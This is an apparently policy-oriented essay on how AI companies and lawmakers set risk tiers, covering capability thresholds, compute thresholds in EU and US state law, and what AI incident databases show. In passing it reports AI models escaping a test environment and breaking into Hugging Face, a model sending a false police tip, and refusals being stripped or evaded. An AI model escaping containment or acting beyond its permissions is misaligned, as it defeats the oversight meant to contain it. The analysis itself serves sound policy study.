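The speed was largely due to the subject. Testers can safely point a model at real, up-to-date software on an isolated computer and see whether it gains control. A single success proves that the model can do so in that case. It also rules out memorisation, provided that nobody had published the flaw the model used. Failure would have been harder to interpret, because the testers might have used poor tools or stopped too soon. Biology has no safe equivalent, because the most convincing test would be to make the weapon.

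OpenAI still had to use judgement. It based the designation on the first of its two conditions for Critical, which requires working attacks on "many" well-defended systems. *Path to Astra* describes successes against browser software and an operating system but does not specify how many systems count as "many", so an outsider could accept every result and still be unable to check the designation.

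The published results came from Astra with the access that OpenAI grants to selected defenders, not from the version most people use. This is a sensible way to find out the most a model can do, but the resulting tier describes the model at its least restricted and gives little information about what an ordinary user can get from it.

### How often the lines moved

Anthropic has revised its scaling policy eight times since September 2023. Six of those revisions, including the latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), changed the capability thresholds or their wording.

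| Version | Date | Change to the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Listed capability thresholds separately from safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | None, but excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the thresholds |
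| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made clear that a doubling of AI progress refers to what AI can do, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | None |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Added that AI tools which merely keep progress from slowing do not meet the AI research threshold |

Some of these changes should reduce errors. Before version 3.1, two careful people could have read the AI research threshold differently and put the same model on opposite sides of it. The effect of version 3.3 is less clear. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes a change in the threshold from helping "moderately resourced" teams with expert backing to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model could plausibly help those teams without being able to replace the specialists.

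Anthropic has also moved the cut-offs on individual tests. In the trial where experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a virus, it had planned to treat an average below 4.5 critical errors as an important warning. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the figure to 1.8. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, above both cut-offs, so the change did not affect its tier. But if a later model averaged three errors, it would trigger the warning under the old cut-off but not under the new one.

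Each change may have good reasons behind it, and never correcting a bad threshold would be worse. But an outsider can't assume that "not crossed" in February and "not crossed" in August were judged against the same threshold. The company rewording the threshold also has a commercial interest in the result and already knows how its latest models perform.

Clearer wording does not make up for thin evidence either. Anthropic decided that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that the decision depended mostly on tests with human experts, some of which may have involved fewer than ten people. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

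### Does "cannot rule out" turn doubt into caution?

Companies can reply that they don't need to know a model's exact tier to act safely. If they apply the stronger safeguards whenever they can't rule out the higher tier, an uncertain test leads to too much protection rather than too little. The rule also gives them practice, as when Anthropic used the early launch of ASL-3 to refine its safeguards before it was sure it needed them. OpenAI took a similar approach in cybersecurity, planning "as though each new model could reach" High. These are good reasons to act before the evidence is complete when a danger could kill thousands of people.

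The rule still depends on how much doubt a company will tolerate. Anthropic admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed its higher threshold for biological and other weapons, which concerns state programmes. It judged that the model had not, and did not apply the stronger ASL-4 safeguards. Similar doubt about the level below had led it to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4. Anthropic had left the later levels largely undefined and has said that one company might be unable to put their safeguards in place alone. A company stands to gain more from concluding that its model falls below the next tier when that tier's duties are harder to meet.

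A precautionary label also has to change what the company does. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026, the ASL-3 filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. The gap covered about 50,000 people. Anthropic disclosed it, and outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but the label still overstated the protection on that traffic.

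Outsiders also learn less about the model from its label. If a company moves a model up a tier whenever it sees at least a 10 percent chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the label shows outsiders only that the company put the chance at 10 percent or more. ASL-3 covers both Opus 4, which may have been below the threshold, and the more capable Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that its uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for action by governments and other companies.

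OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra by announcing its uncertainty and its finding separately. It tightened its controls on 7 August without claiming that Astra had reached Critical, and it changed the classification once it had better evidence. Anthropic was also open about its doubts in its announcements, but anyone who sees only "ASL-3" in a list of models cannot tell whether the label reflects a finding or a precaution. Publishing "not ruled out" as a separate status, with the date and the main evidence, would let a company keep the extra protection without implying that it knows what the model can do.

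## Do compute thresholds catch the models that matter?

Assigning a model to a capability tier can take weeks of testing, and outsiders can rarely check the result. Lawmakers have mostly avoided that problem by setting thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model. When officials in Brussels and Washington chose their thresholds in late 2023, only a handful of models had passed 10^25 operations and none was known to have passed 10^26. Training compute was then a fair guide to which models were the most capable, but it has become a worse one. By late 2026, some of the world's most capable models fell below California's threshold.

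### Why lawmakers count operations

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using huge amounts of text. The standard estimate of the number of operations required is 6 × the parameters in use at any moment × the tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Another estimate multiplies the hardware's speed by the training time. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, does about 10^19 a second. It would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116.

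A company has to book the chips for a training run that large months ahead, so it knows before training starts whether its model will cross the compute threshold. California built this advantage into SB 53, which requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year. According to the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act*, the reviewers must aim for definitions that developers can apply early and simply, and that other people can verify.

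Compute does well on the first two. Verification is harder because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. Data centre owners have records that could help, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, notes that California and New York put duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered compute providers too, but the governor vetoed it.

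### What each law counts

The EU's threshold is a cumulative total of 10^25 operations, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. California's total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes afterwards, so a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold.

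CSIS traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought a specialised biology model could be worrying at a thousandth of the compute set by the general threshold. The state laws kept only the general threshold.

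Operation counts also depend on numerical precision. Chips can work with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and most newer chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. Two companies could therefore use the same chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

### The Claude models below California's line

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, cites a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning.

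Anthropic did not say which models it meant. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above the line and Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it. If he is right, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had placed in a "gray zone" for automating AI research, is below the line.

Under the EU's rules, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. The same model is not a frontier model under California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at 10^26. If even one of Anthropic's models had crossed that threshold, the company would still be a frontier developer and would need a safety framework for the models above it. But SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish anything when it released the smaller model. Anthropic publishes long reports on such models anyway, but this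 is company policy and could change. New York's law would leave much the same gap.

Kaplan gave no figures for individual models, so it is unclear how many Claude models also fall below the EU's line. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, describes comments by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said the company had recommended since June that lawmakers lower the line to 10^25 for large developers. He expected this to bring in more Claude models, which suggests that some lie between the two lines. He also expected it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A company asking for a rule that would burden it more than its rivals deserves some credence, although nobody outside the company can check the claim about efficiency.

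McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 line for a gap that opened in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That explanation is doubtful, or at least incomplete, because lowering the compute line alone might have changed nothing. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and stealing a password causes neither. OpenAI's proposed remedy does not involve compute either. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says the company wants the law to make developers monitor models still in training or evaluation for attempts to get past other people's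 security.

The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, but he lowered his estimate after reading Kaplan's statement that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. A regulator with the power to demand a developer's records could get a more accurate figure, but outsiders could not check it.

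### How fast a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs *C* operations today will need *C* ÷ 6^*t* after *t* years. The table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 operations now and includes a slower rate because such estimates are uncertain.

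| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold yearly gain | Operations needed, threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. A model that only just counts as a frontier model in California today could be matched in two years by one trained with little more than a quarter of the EU's threshold. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would cover new models with that capability for about 15 months, or a little over two years at the slower rate.

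These projections probably overstate how dangerous small developers will be. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a fourfold gain at 10^25. A company with far less compute than Anthropic therefore can't assume it will get the same sixfold gain each year, even if it knows all the methods.

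The law firm Orrick warned of the opposite problem, "scope creep," in its guide *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). As chips improved and spending grew, it expected more and more models to cross 10^26, including models from companies nowhere near the frontier.

Both kinds of drift can happen at once, and they require opposite corrections. Suppose that in two years the best models use 10^27 operations, twenty ordinary ones use 2 × 10^26 each, and the capability that worries people today takes 2.8 × 10^24. The threshold should rise if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced developers, but fall by a factor of about 36 if it is meant to cover every model that can do a particular dangerous thing. SB 53's use of the word "frontier" suggests the first aim, while its definition of catastrophic risk suggests the second. In 2023 a single threshold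 could serve both aims because the most advanced models were also the only ones anybody thought might be dangerous.

### Compute that the laws miss

A model's abilities also depend on computing done after training. Many models now reason at length before answering, and a user can run one many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 2 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can tell when one has worked, a hundred attempts give an 87 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). None of this later computing counts towards the EU's or California's threshold.

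Repeated attempts at a task use a tiny amount of computing compared with training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the figures needed to compare the two for its V3 model of December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a hundred attempts of a million tokens each would take about 7 × 10^18 operations, less than a four-hundred-thousandth of the training total. A law could not simply add run-time computing to the training count, because the total would barely change even when the model's chance of success had risen fortyfold.

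V3 was also an early sign that a capable model could fall below both thresholds. Its main training run used about a third of the EU's compute threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 to make R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

Distillation is another way to keep a capable model below the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the computing. Suppose the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^23 operations. If a teacher with 500 billion parameters generates a tenth of those tokens, that takes another 5 × 10^23. The EU's rules count the computing used to generate this synthetic data, but the total is still only 1.1 × 10^24, about a ninth of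 the threshold. The passage of the Act that explains the count does not mention the teacher's own training, which took most of the computing.

New York's legislature anticipated this. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act close to California's.

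Fine-tuning someone else's model takes even less compute. A person who downloads a powerful model can strip out its refusals with very little. California's definition of a frontier developer covers only someone who has used, or intends to use, the full 10^26 operations, so that person has no duties under the state's law. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's compute. This rule sensibly spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for customer service, but it is a poor way to find the modifications that make a model more dangerous, since those can be among the ones that need the least compute.

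### Do companies stop just below a legal line?

So far, the models below the compute threshold are there because of better engineering. Ziosi and colleagues warned that companies may also game thresholds, as companies in other industries have done.

The best-measured case is France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used records from 1995 to 2007 and found that French firms clustered just below the threshold, with more than twice as many at 49 employees as at 50. From the size of this cluster, they estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. They put the total cost at about 3.4 percent of GDP if wages are slow to fall, and 1.3 percent if wages can fall freely.

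Some of the pile-up may exist only in reported staff numbers. In *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés*, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found much weaker clustering in payroll records than in tax records. Firms seem to have had, and used, some freedom in how they counted their staff.

American banks behaved similarly after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra costs on those with more than $10 billion in assets. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just under the threshold grew more slowly once the law was in place.

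The closest parallel in AI concerns chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly that rate. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, a nearly identical chip with a rate of 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government rewrote the rule to cover the A800.

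No comparable evidence exists for the training of AI models. To find clustering just below a threshold, researchers would need to know each model's compute to within perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and the public estimates for Claude were wrong by far more. Kaplan's disclosure of "considerably less" than 10^26 doesn't fit a company trying to stop just short of the threshold, and Anthropic has been asking for a lower one.

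The incentive to stay below the threshold is also weaker than in France for now. A company with one model above 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, and the duties that SB 53 adds for each further model are mostly paperwork. But staying below the threshold would barely slow a developer down. Cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 0.99 × 10^26 would remove a tenth of its compute, which at sixfold yearly gains is about three weeks of progress. If legislators attach heavier duties to the threshold, such as compulsory outside testing, some companies will probably make such cuts. There will probably also be disputes over what counts as a "material modification", as the French experience with headcounts suggests.

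### A first filter, and who can correct it

Like Koessler and colleagues, defenders of compute thresholds usually treat compute as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. Most AI systems use far fewer than 10^25 operations, so a threshold at that level spares almost every developer from having to prove that its product is harmless.

This is a good defence of using compute as a filter, but a weak defence of setting the threshold at 10^26. If the closer look is a round of tests, a false alarm wastes some money and a few weeks, whereas a model that the filter misses may get no official scrutiny, which is a reason to set the threshold low. A high threshold makes more sense if every model above it immediately faces expensive duties. SB 53's duties are fairly light, so its high threshold is harder to justify on these grounds.

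Regulators also need to be able to correct a compute threshold's mistakes. The European Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it. One criterion for designation is reach, which the AI Act presumes to be high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This criterion reflects exposure, which compute doesn't measure. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. With these powers, the EU could in principle have dealt with a model like R1 whatever its compute.

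An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly, amendments replaced that power with an annual report of recommendations to the legislature and removed all models below the compute threshold from the law's coverage. The text of the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), still includes a finding that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

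This restraint can be defended. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value lies in leaving most developers alone, and a small company can't easily tell whether the law will apply to it if an official can redraw the boundary at will. But the same article says the law's success depends on California continuing to update its definition of "frontier". A state review published in November, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), goes further by recommending baseline standards for all AI companies.

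The technology department's first report on the definitions is due by 1 January 2027, about 15 months after the governor signed SB 53. At the rate Ho and colleagues report, the compute needed for any given capability will have fallen almost tenfold in that time, and the legislature will still have to pass a bill to change the threshold.

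## Which tier were AI systems in when they did harm?

One way to check a tier system is to look at harms that have already happened and find out which tier the AI was in. Researchers did this with the EU's use-based tiers and found that about seven in ten recorded incidents involved systems below the top two tiers. Capability tiers are harder to check this way because reports of harm often don't say which model was involved.

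### Where the records come from

The best-known record of AI harm is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which its editors build mainly from news stories. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the editors count any alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second database that relies more on software to find and group the stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two with a third database, removed duplicates and screened the OECD's stories for actual harm. It counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

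The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to assign incidents in the AI Incident Database to the four tiers of the EU's AI Act. The initiative reports 5 percent of incidents in the prohibited tier, 26 percent in the high-risk tier, and the remaining 69 percent in the two lower tiers.

These tiers classify AI systems by use, so they do not show how capable a system was. Making deepfake videos, the most common purpose in the MIT data, mostly carries only transparency duties. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the bottom tier as a residual category for every system that fits nowhere else, in a scheme based on lawmakers' abstract assessment of risk. An incident can therefore fall in the bottom tier because nobody thought to list that use.

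One advantage of these figures as a test is that the Act's high-risk duties can't have lowered the high-risk tier's share by preventing harm. Most of the incidents happened before August 2026, the earliest the duties were due to apply.

### How far to trust the labels

Simon Mylius built the tool behind the MIT figures. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that a language model first summarises the reports of an incident and classifies it. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of the harm in ten categories, such as physical injury and financial loss. It rates severity from a structured list of harms alone, because commentary in the original articles had caused errors. In early spot checks, about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

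*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) reports a later check of the EU tiers, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the EU tier was only moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. Four of the eight language models tested scored below zero against the reviewers' agreed answers, though the model then used in the tracker did not.

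The researchers then clarified the instructions, and the best model matched the human level. But they had written the clarifications using the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. Of the models' mistakes, 57 percent were too low and 43 percent were too high, which suggests that many cancel out in the totals.

The percentages have changed, however. An earlier version of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covered about 1,200 incidents and put 3 percent in the prohibited tier and 35 percent, or roughly 425, in the high-risk tier. The tracker now covers 1,600, according to the Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* If the newer high-risk share of 26 percent applies to all of them, about 415 are high-risk, so the number of high-risk incidents stayed roughly flat while the database grew by about 400. Either hardly any of the new incidents were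 high-risk, or relabelling moved some of the old ones to a lower tier. In both versions, most incidents fall below the two upper tiers (62 percent in the earlier one and 69 percent in the later one).

### What the news leaves out

Journalists and editors decide what enters these databases. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) groups by theme the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and political influence operations, with 25. The second group was large partly because Atherton had searched Kosovo's local news for older cases that outsiders had missed. He warns against using the group sizes to measure how often each harm happens.

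Entries also differ widely in how much harm they cover. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of others without their consent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak, which is four times the total number of incidents in the AIID by the end of July. The AIID gives all of this one entry, the same as it gives the wrongful arrest of one person.

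Some harms are mild but continuing and spread across a large population, so they never become an event that a journalist could report. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. ChatGPT may not have caused any of this, since many people have such symptoms anyway. But if it made even a small fraction of these people worse, the harm could exceed everything in the chatbot section of the database without producing a news story.

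These gaps probably make the high-risk tier look less harmful than it is. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, so that kind of harm is less likely to be reported than a fake video of a celebrity, which is public from the start. The AIID has one entry for the hiring company Eightfold AI, whose tools allegedly scored applicants in secret, but nobody knows how many of those applicants the software treated unfairly.

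*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the databases as a reasonable lower bound on most kinds of harm. A lower bound on each kind can still give the wrong proportions. Suppose hiring software and deepfakes each cause 500 incidents, and journalists report 10 percent of the hiring incidents and 50 percent of the deepfake incidents. The databases would contain 50 hiring incidents and 250 deepfake incidents, so hiring software would appear to cause 17 percent of the incidents instead of half.

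Companies know about many more incidents than the public does. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an Axios report that AI laboratories had found tens of thousands of security incidents involving their own AI agents, most of which had caused no known harm in the outside world. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with public companies' filings to the US financial regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent.

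Other industries have much better incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Of the nine safety-critical industries studied, eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

### Does the picture change for severe harms?

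A regulator might reasonably care more about a few deaths than about hundreds of fake advertisements. MIT's charts let readers select severe incidents, but its written summary gives the split between EU tiers only for all incidents. A split for severe incidents would also be less reliable, because the two reviewers agreed even less about severity (a score of 0.31) than about tiers.

The severity scale also leaves out some serious harms. Gomez and colleagues wrote criteria for deciding which incidents deserve an international response and tested them on ten cases. Neither the Grok images nor psychological harm from chatbots reached the fourth of five severity levels, "severe", in any category. Each scored three in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores. A filter set at level four would remove both cases. The systems involved would mostly fall in the lower capability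 tiers, so the upper tiers' share of the remaining incidents would rise partly because of how the researchers defined severity.

The most serious cases in the AIID fall into several tiers. In the batch that Atherton describes, a patient had a stroke, allegedly after an error by an AI navigation system used in sinus surgery. That system would probably count as high-risk because it is part of a medical device. Another entry concerns a mass shooting that the gunman allegedly planned with help from ChatGPT, a general chatbot. A third concerns an AI targeting system reportedly linked to a deadly strike on a school, and the Act does not cover military uses. Counting only severe harms would probably increase the high-risk tier's share, since medical devices and vehicles can injure people directly, but the lower tiers would still contain some cases.

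### Do other collections give the same answer?

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger dataset of 54,386 incidents drawn from news in several languages. The software that grouped the news reports into incidents tends to split one event into several. In a test, it produced 476 groups from 351 real incidents. At that rate, the true total would be about 40,000.

Zhang and colleagues also used a model to label each incident with an EU tier, but its labels were right only 54 percent of the time in testing, too unreliable to confirm or contradict MIT's split. The kinds of harm are more informative, although software assigned those too. In the largest group, at 20 percent, the systems were not capable or robust enough for their task. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm come next at 18 percent, and fraud and manipulation make up 12 percent.

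In the earlier MIT data, fraud and manipulation accounted for 27 percent of incidents, while cyberattacks and weapons accounted for at most 8 percent. Companies' capability tiers mainly track cyberattacks and weapons, so they target either under a tenth or nearly a fifth of reported incidents, depending on the database. Some of the gap between databases probably comes from their sources. About two-thirds of RiskNet's incident reports come from a single commercial collection of Chinese news, while the AIID draws more on English-language reporting.

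For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), two researchers, rather than software, read 499 reports of harm from AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Someone had deliberately misused the AI in 198 of them, or 40 percent. In most cases the victims were people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake image. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found instead that most of the harm fell on the person using the system.

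Very few of the 499 incidents involved a failure of safeguards. The researchers recorded 13 in which a safety feature failed or caused a new problem, and 19 in which a user got round the system's defences with carefully worded requests. In many of the others, the tool worked as designed, as a voice-cloning program does when a scammer clones a voice. Stronger protection against dangerous requests, which is a large part of what a higher capability tier brings, would have changed little in such cases.

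### The capability tiers in documented cases

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI, contains 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026. The reports name a model in only 119 of them, so we can't look up the capability tier for the other 170. If the named models were all in a top tier, the top tiers' share of all 289 attacks could be anywhere from 41 to 100 percent. If none were, it could be from zero to 59 percent.

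Individual cases give a clearer picture, though they aren't a fair sample because they are the ones that attracted attention. Several of the lawsuits and complaints over ChatGPT name GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 includes a suit filed in January alleging that the model encouraged a Colorado man's suicide, and the case of a California man whose delusions it allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide. In June 2025, OpenAI described its models as only approaching the High threshold for biology, so GPT-4o was below it.

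Many of the sexual deepfakes came from tools that the big companies' tiers don't cover. Li and colleagues could identify the software behind some of the apps that "undress" people in photographs, and the makers of those apps had built them on image generators that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion. Scam reports often don't identify the software, because a family that has lost money to a cloned voice can't tell which program made the voice.

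In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-backed group in China had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and political organisations, with some success, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's AI was used by Chinese hackers to run a Cyberattack*. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention". The AI Incident Database lists reports that questioned this account, and some security researchers doubted that the AI could have done so much without people. Anthropic was then running some models under ASL-2 and others under ASL-3, and news reports mostly refer to "Claude" or "Claude Code" without a version, so the model's tier usually can't be determined from them.

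The last case involved no attacker. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2.

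| Harm | Model | Tier at the time | Did a capability threshold cover the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and delusions alleged in cases over ChatGPT, 2025 and 2026 | GPT-4o, where the record names a version | Below High | No. The closest category was persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in April 2025 |
| Sexual images of real people, early 2026 | Grok | Outside the schemes of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No |
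| Apps that "undress" people in photographs | Stable Diffusion and similar models, where known | Outside those schemes | No |
| Scams with cloned voices or faces | Often unnamed | Unknown | No |
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Claude, version unclear | ASL-2 or ASL-3 | No. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | No. Anthropic's sabotage threshold concerns catastrophes |

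For most of these harms, the model's tier was irrelevant rather than wrong. ASL-3 concerns weapons of mass destruction, so even if the spies used an ASL-3 model, its tier would not have indicated a risk of espionage. If they had used ChatGPT instead, the campaign would have fallen within an area that OpenAI does track.

### The case for the capability tiers

Defenders of the tiers can fairly ask for a test on the harms that the tiers track, since companies never designed them to predict scams or bad advice. Cyberattacks are the only tracked danger with a substantial public record, and that record gives the tiers some support. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, the share of cases in which the AI carried out part of the attack itself rose as models became more capable, from none of 27 in 2024 to 13 of 80 (16 percent) in 2025 and 79 of 177 (45 percent) in 2026.

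Anthropic found a similar pattern when it analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*, 67 percent had used AI for preparatory work such as writing malware, while only 6.5 percent had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. Anthropic rated 33 percent of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and a larger share in the second six months.

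The strongest models have also been involved in serious incidents. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, but not Astra. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI发布技术报告* that OpenAI had already rated Sol High, but that its standard safeguards applied to the version on sale, not to the one involved in the incident.

All this fits the claim that more capable models are more dangerous in cyberattacks, but it does not show that a tier line falls in the right place. Attackers may simply have become more practised over the same two years. The record also over-represents cases involving companies that investigate misuse and publish their findings. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer has no account for a company to ban. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, describes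 hackers who more than doubled their attacks with help from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and also used Claude Code and ChatGPT. If attackers often mix models, an attack may not belong to any one tier.

A stronger defence is that the tiers' safeguards may have prevented the harms that would have confirmed the tiers. Suppose models in the upper tier would cause *k* times as much harm as those in the lower tier if neither had safeguards, and the upper tier's safeguards prevent a fraction *r* of it. Recorded harm from the upper tier will then be *k*(1 − *r*) times that from the lower tier. If the upper tier is ten times as dangerous and its safeguards stop 95 percent of the harm, it will appear half as dangerous as the lower tier. The order reverses whenever *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*, which is 90 percent in this example.

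This could explain why no model has yet contributed to a mass-casualty attack, but so could the difficulty of making the weapons or a shortage of people who want to make them. Records of failed attempts would help distinguish these explanations. If companies blocked many capable people who were seriously trying to make weapons, the safeguards probably mattered, but if hardly anyone tried, the absence of attacks is weak evidence about either the safeguards or the tiers. Wei and Heim therefore count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents worth reporting.

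Near misses are easy to overlook, though. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten cases. Under those criteria, the only case involving chemical or biological weapons, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, needed no international response. They also point out that most reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 begin only after harm has occurred. An official record built on those duties would leave out most of the evidence that safeguards had worked.

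The prevention argument is also limited, because safeguards can explain the absence only of harms they are designed to stop. Filters against weapons requests don't stop voice-cloning scams or chatbots that encourage delusions. Those harms are common enough to count, and if higher-tier models caused more of them, weapons safeguards would not have hidden the pattern.

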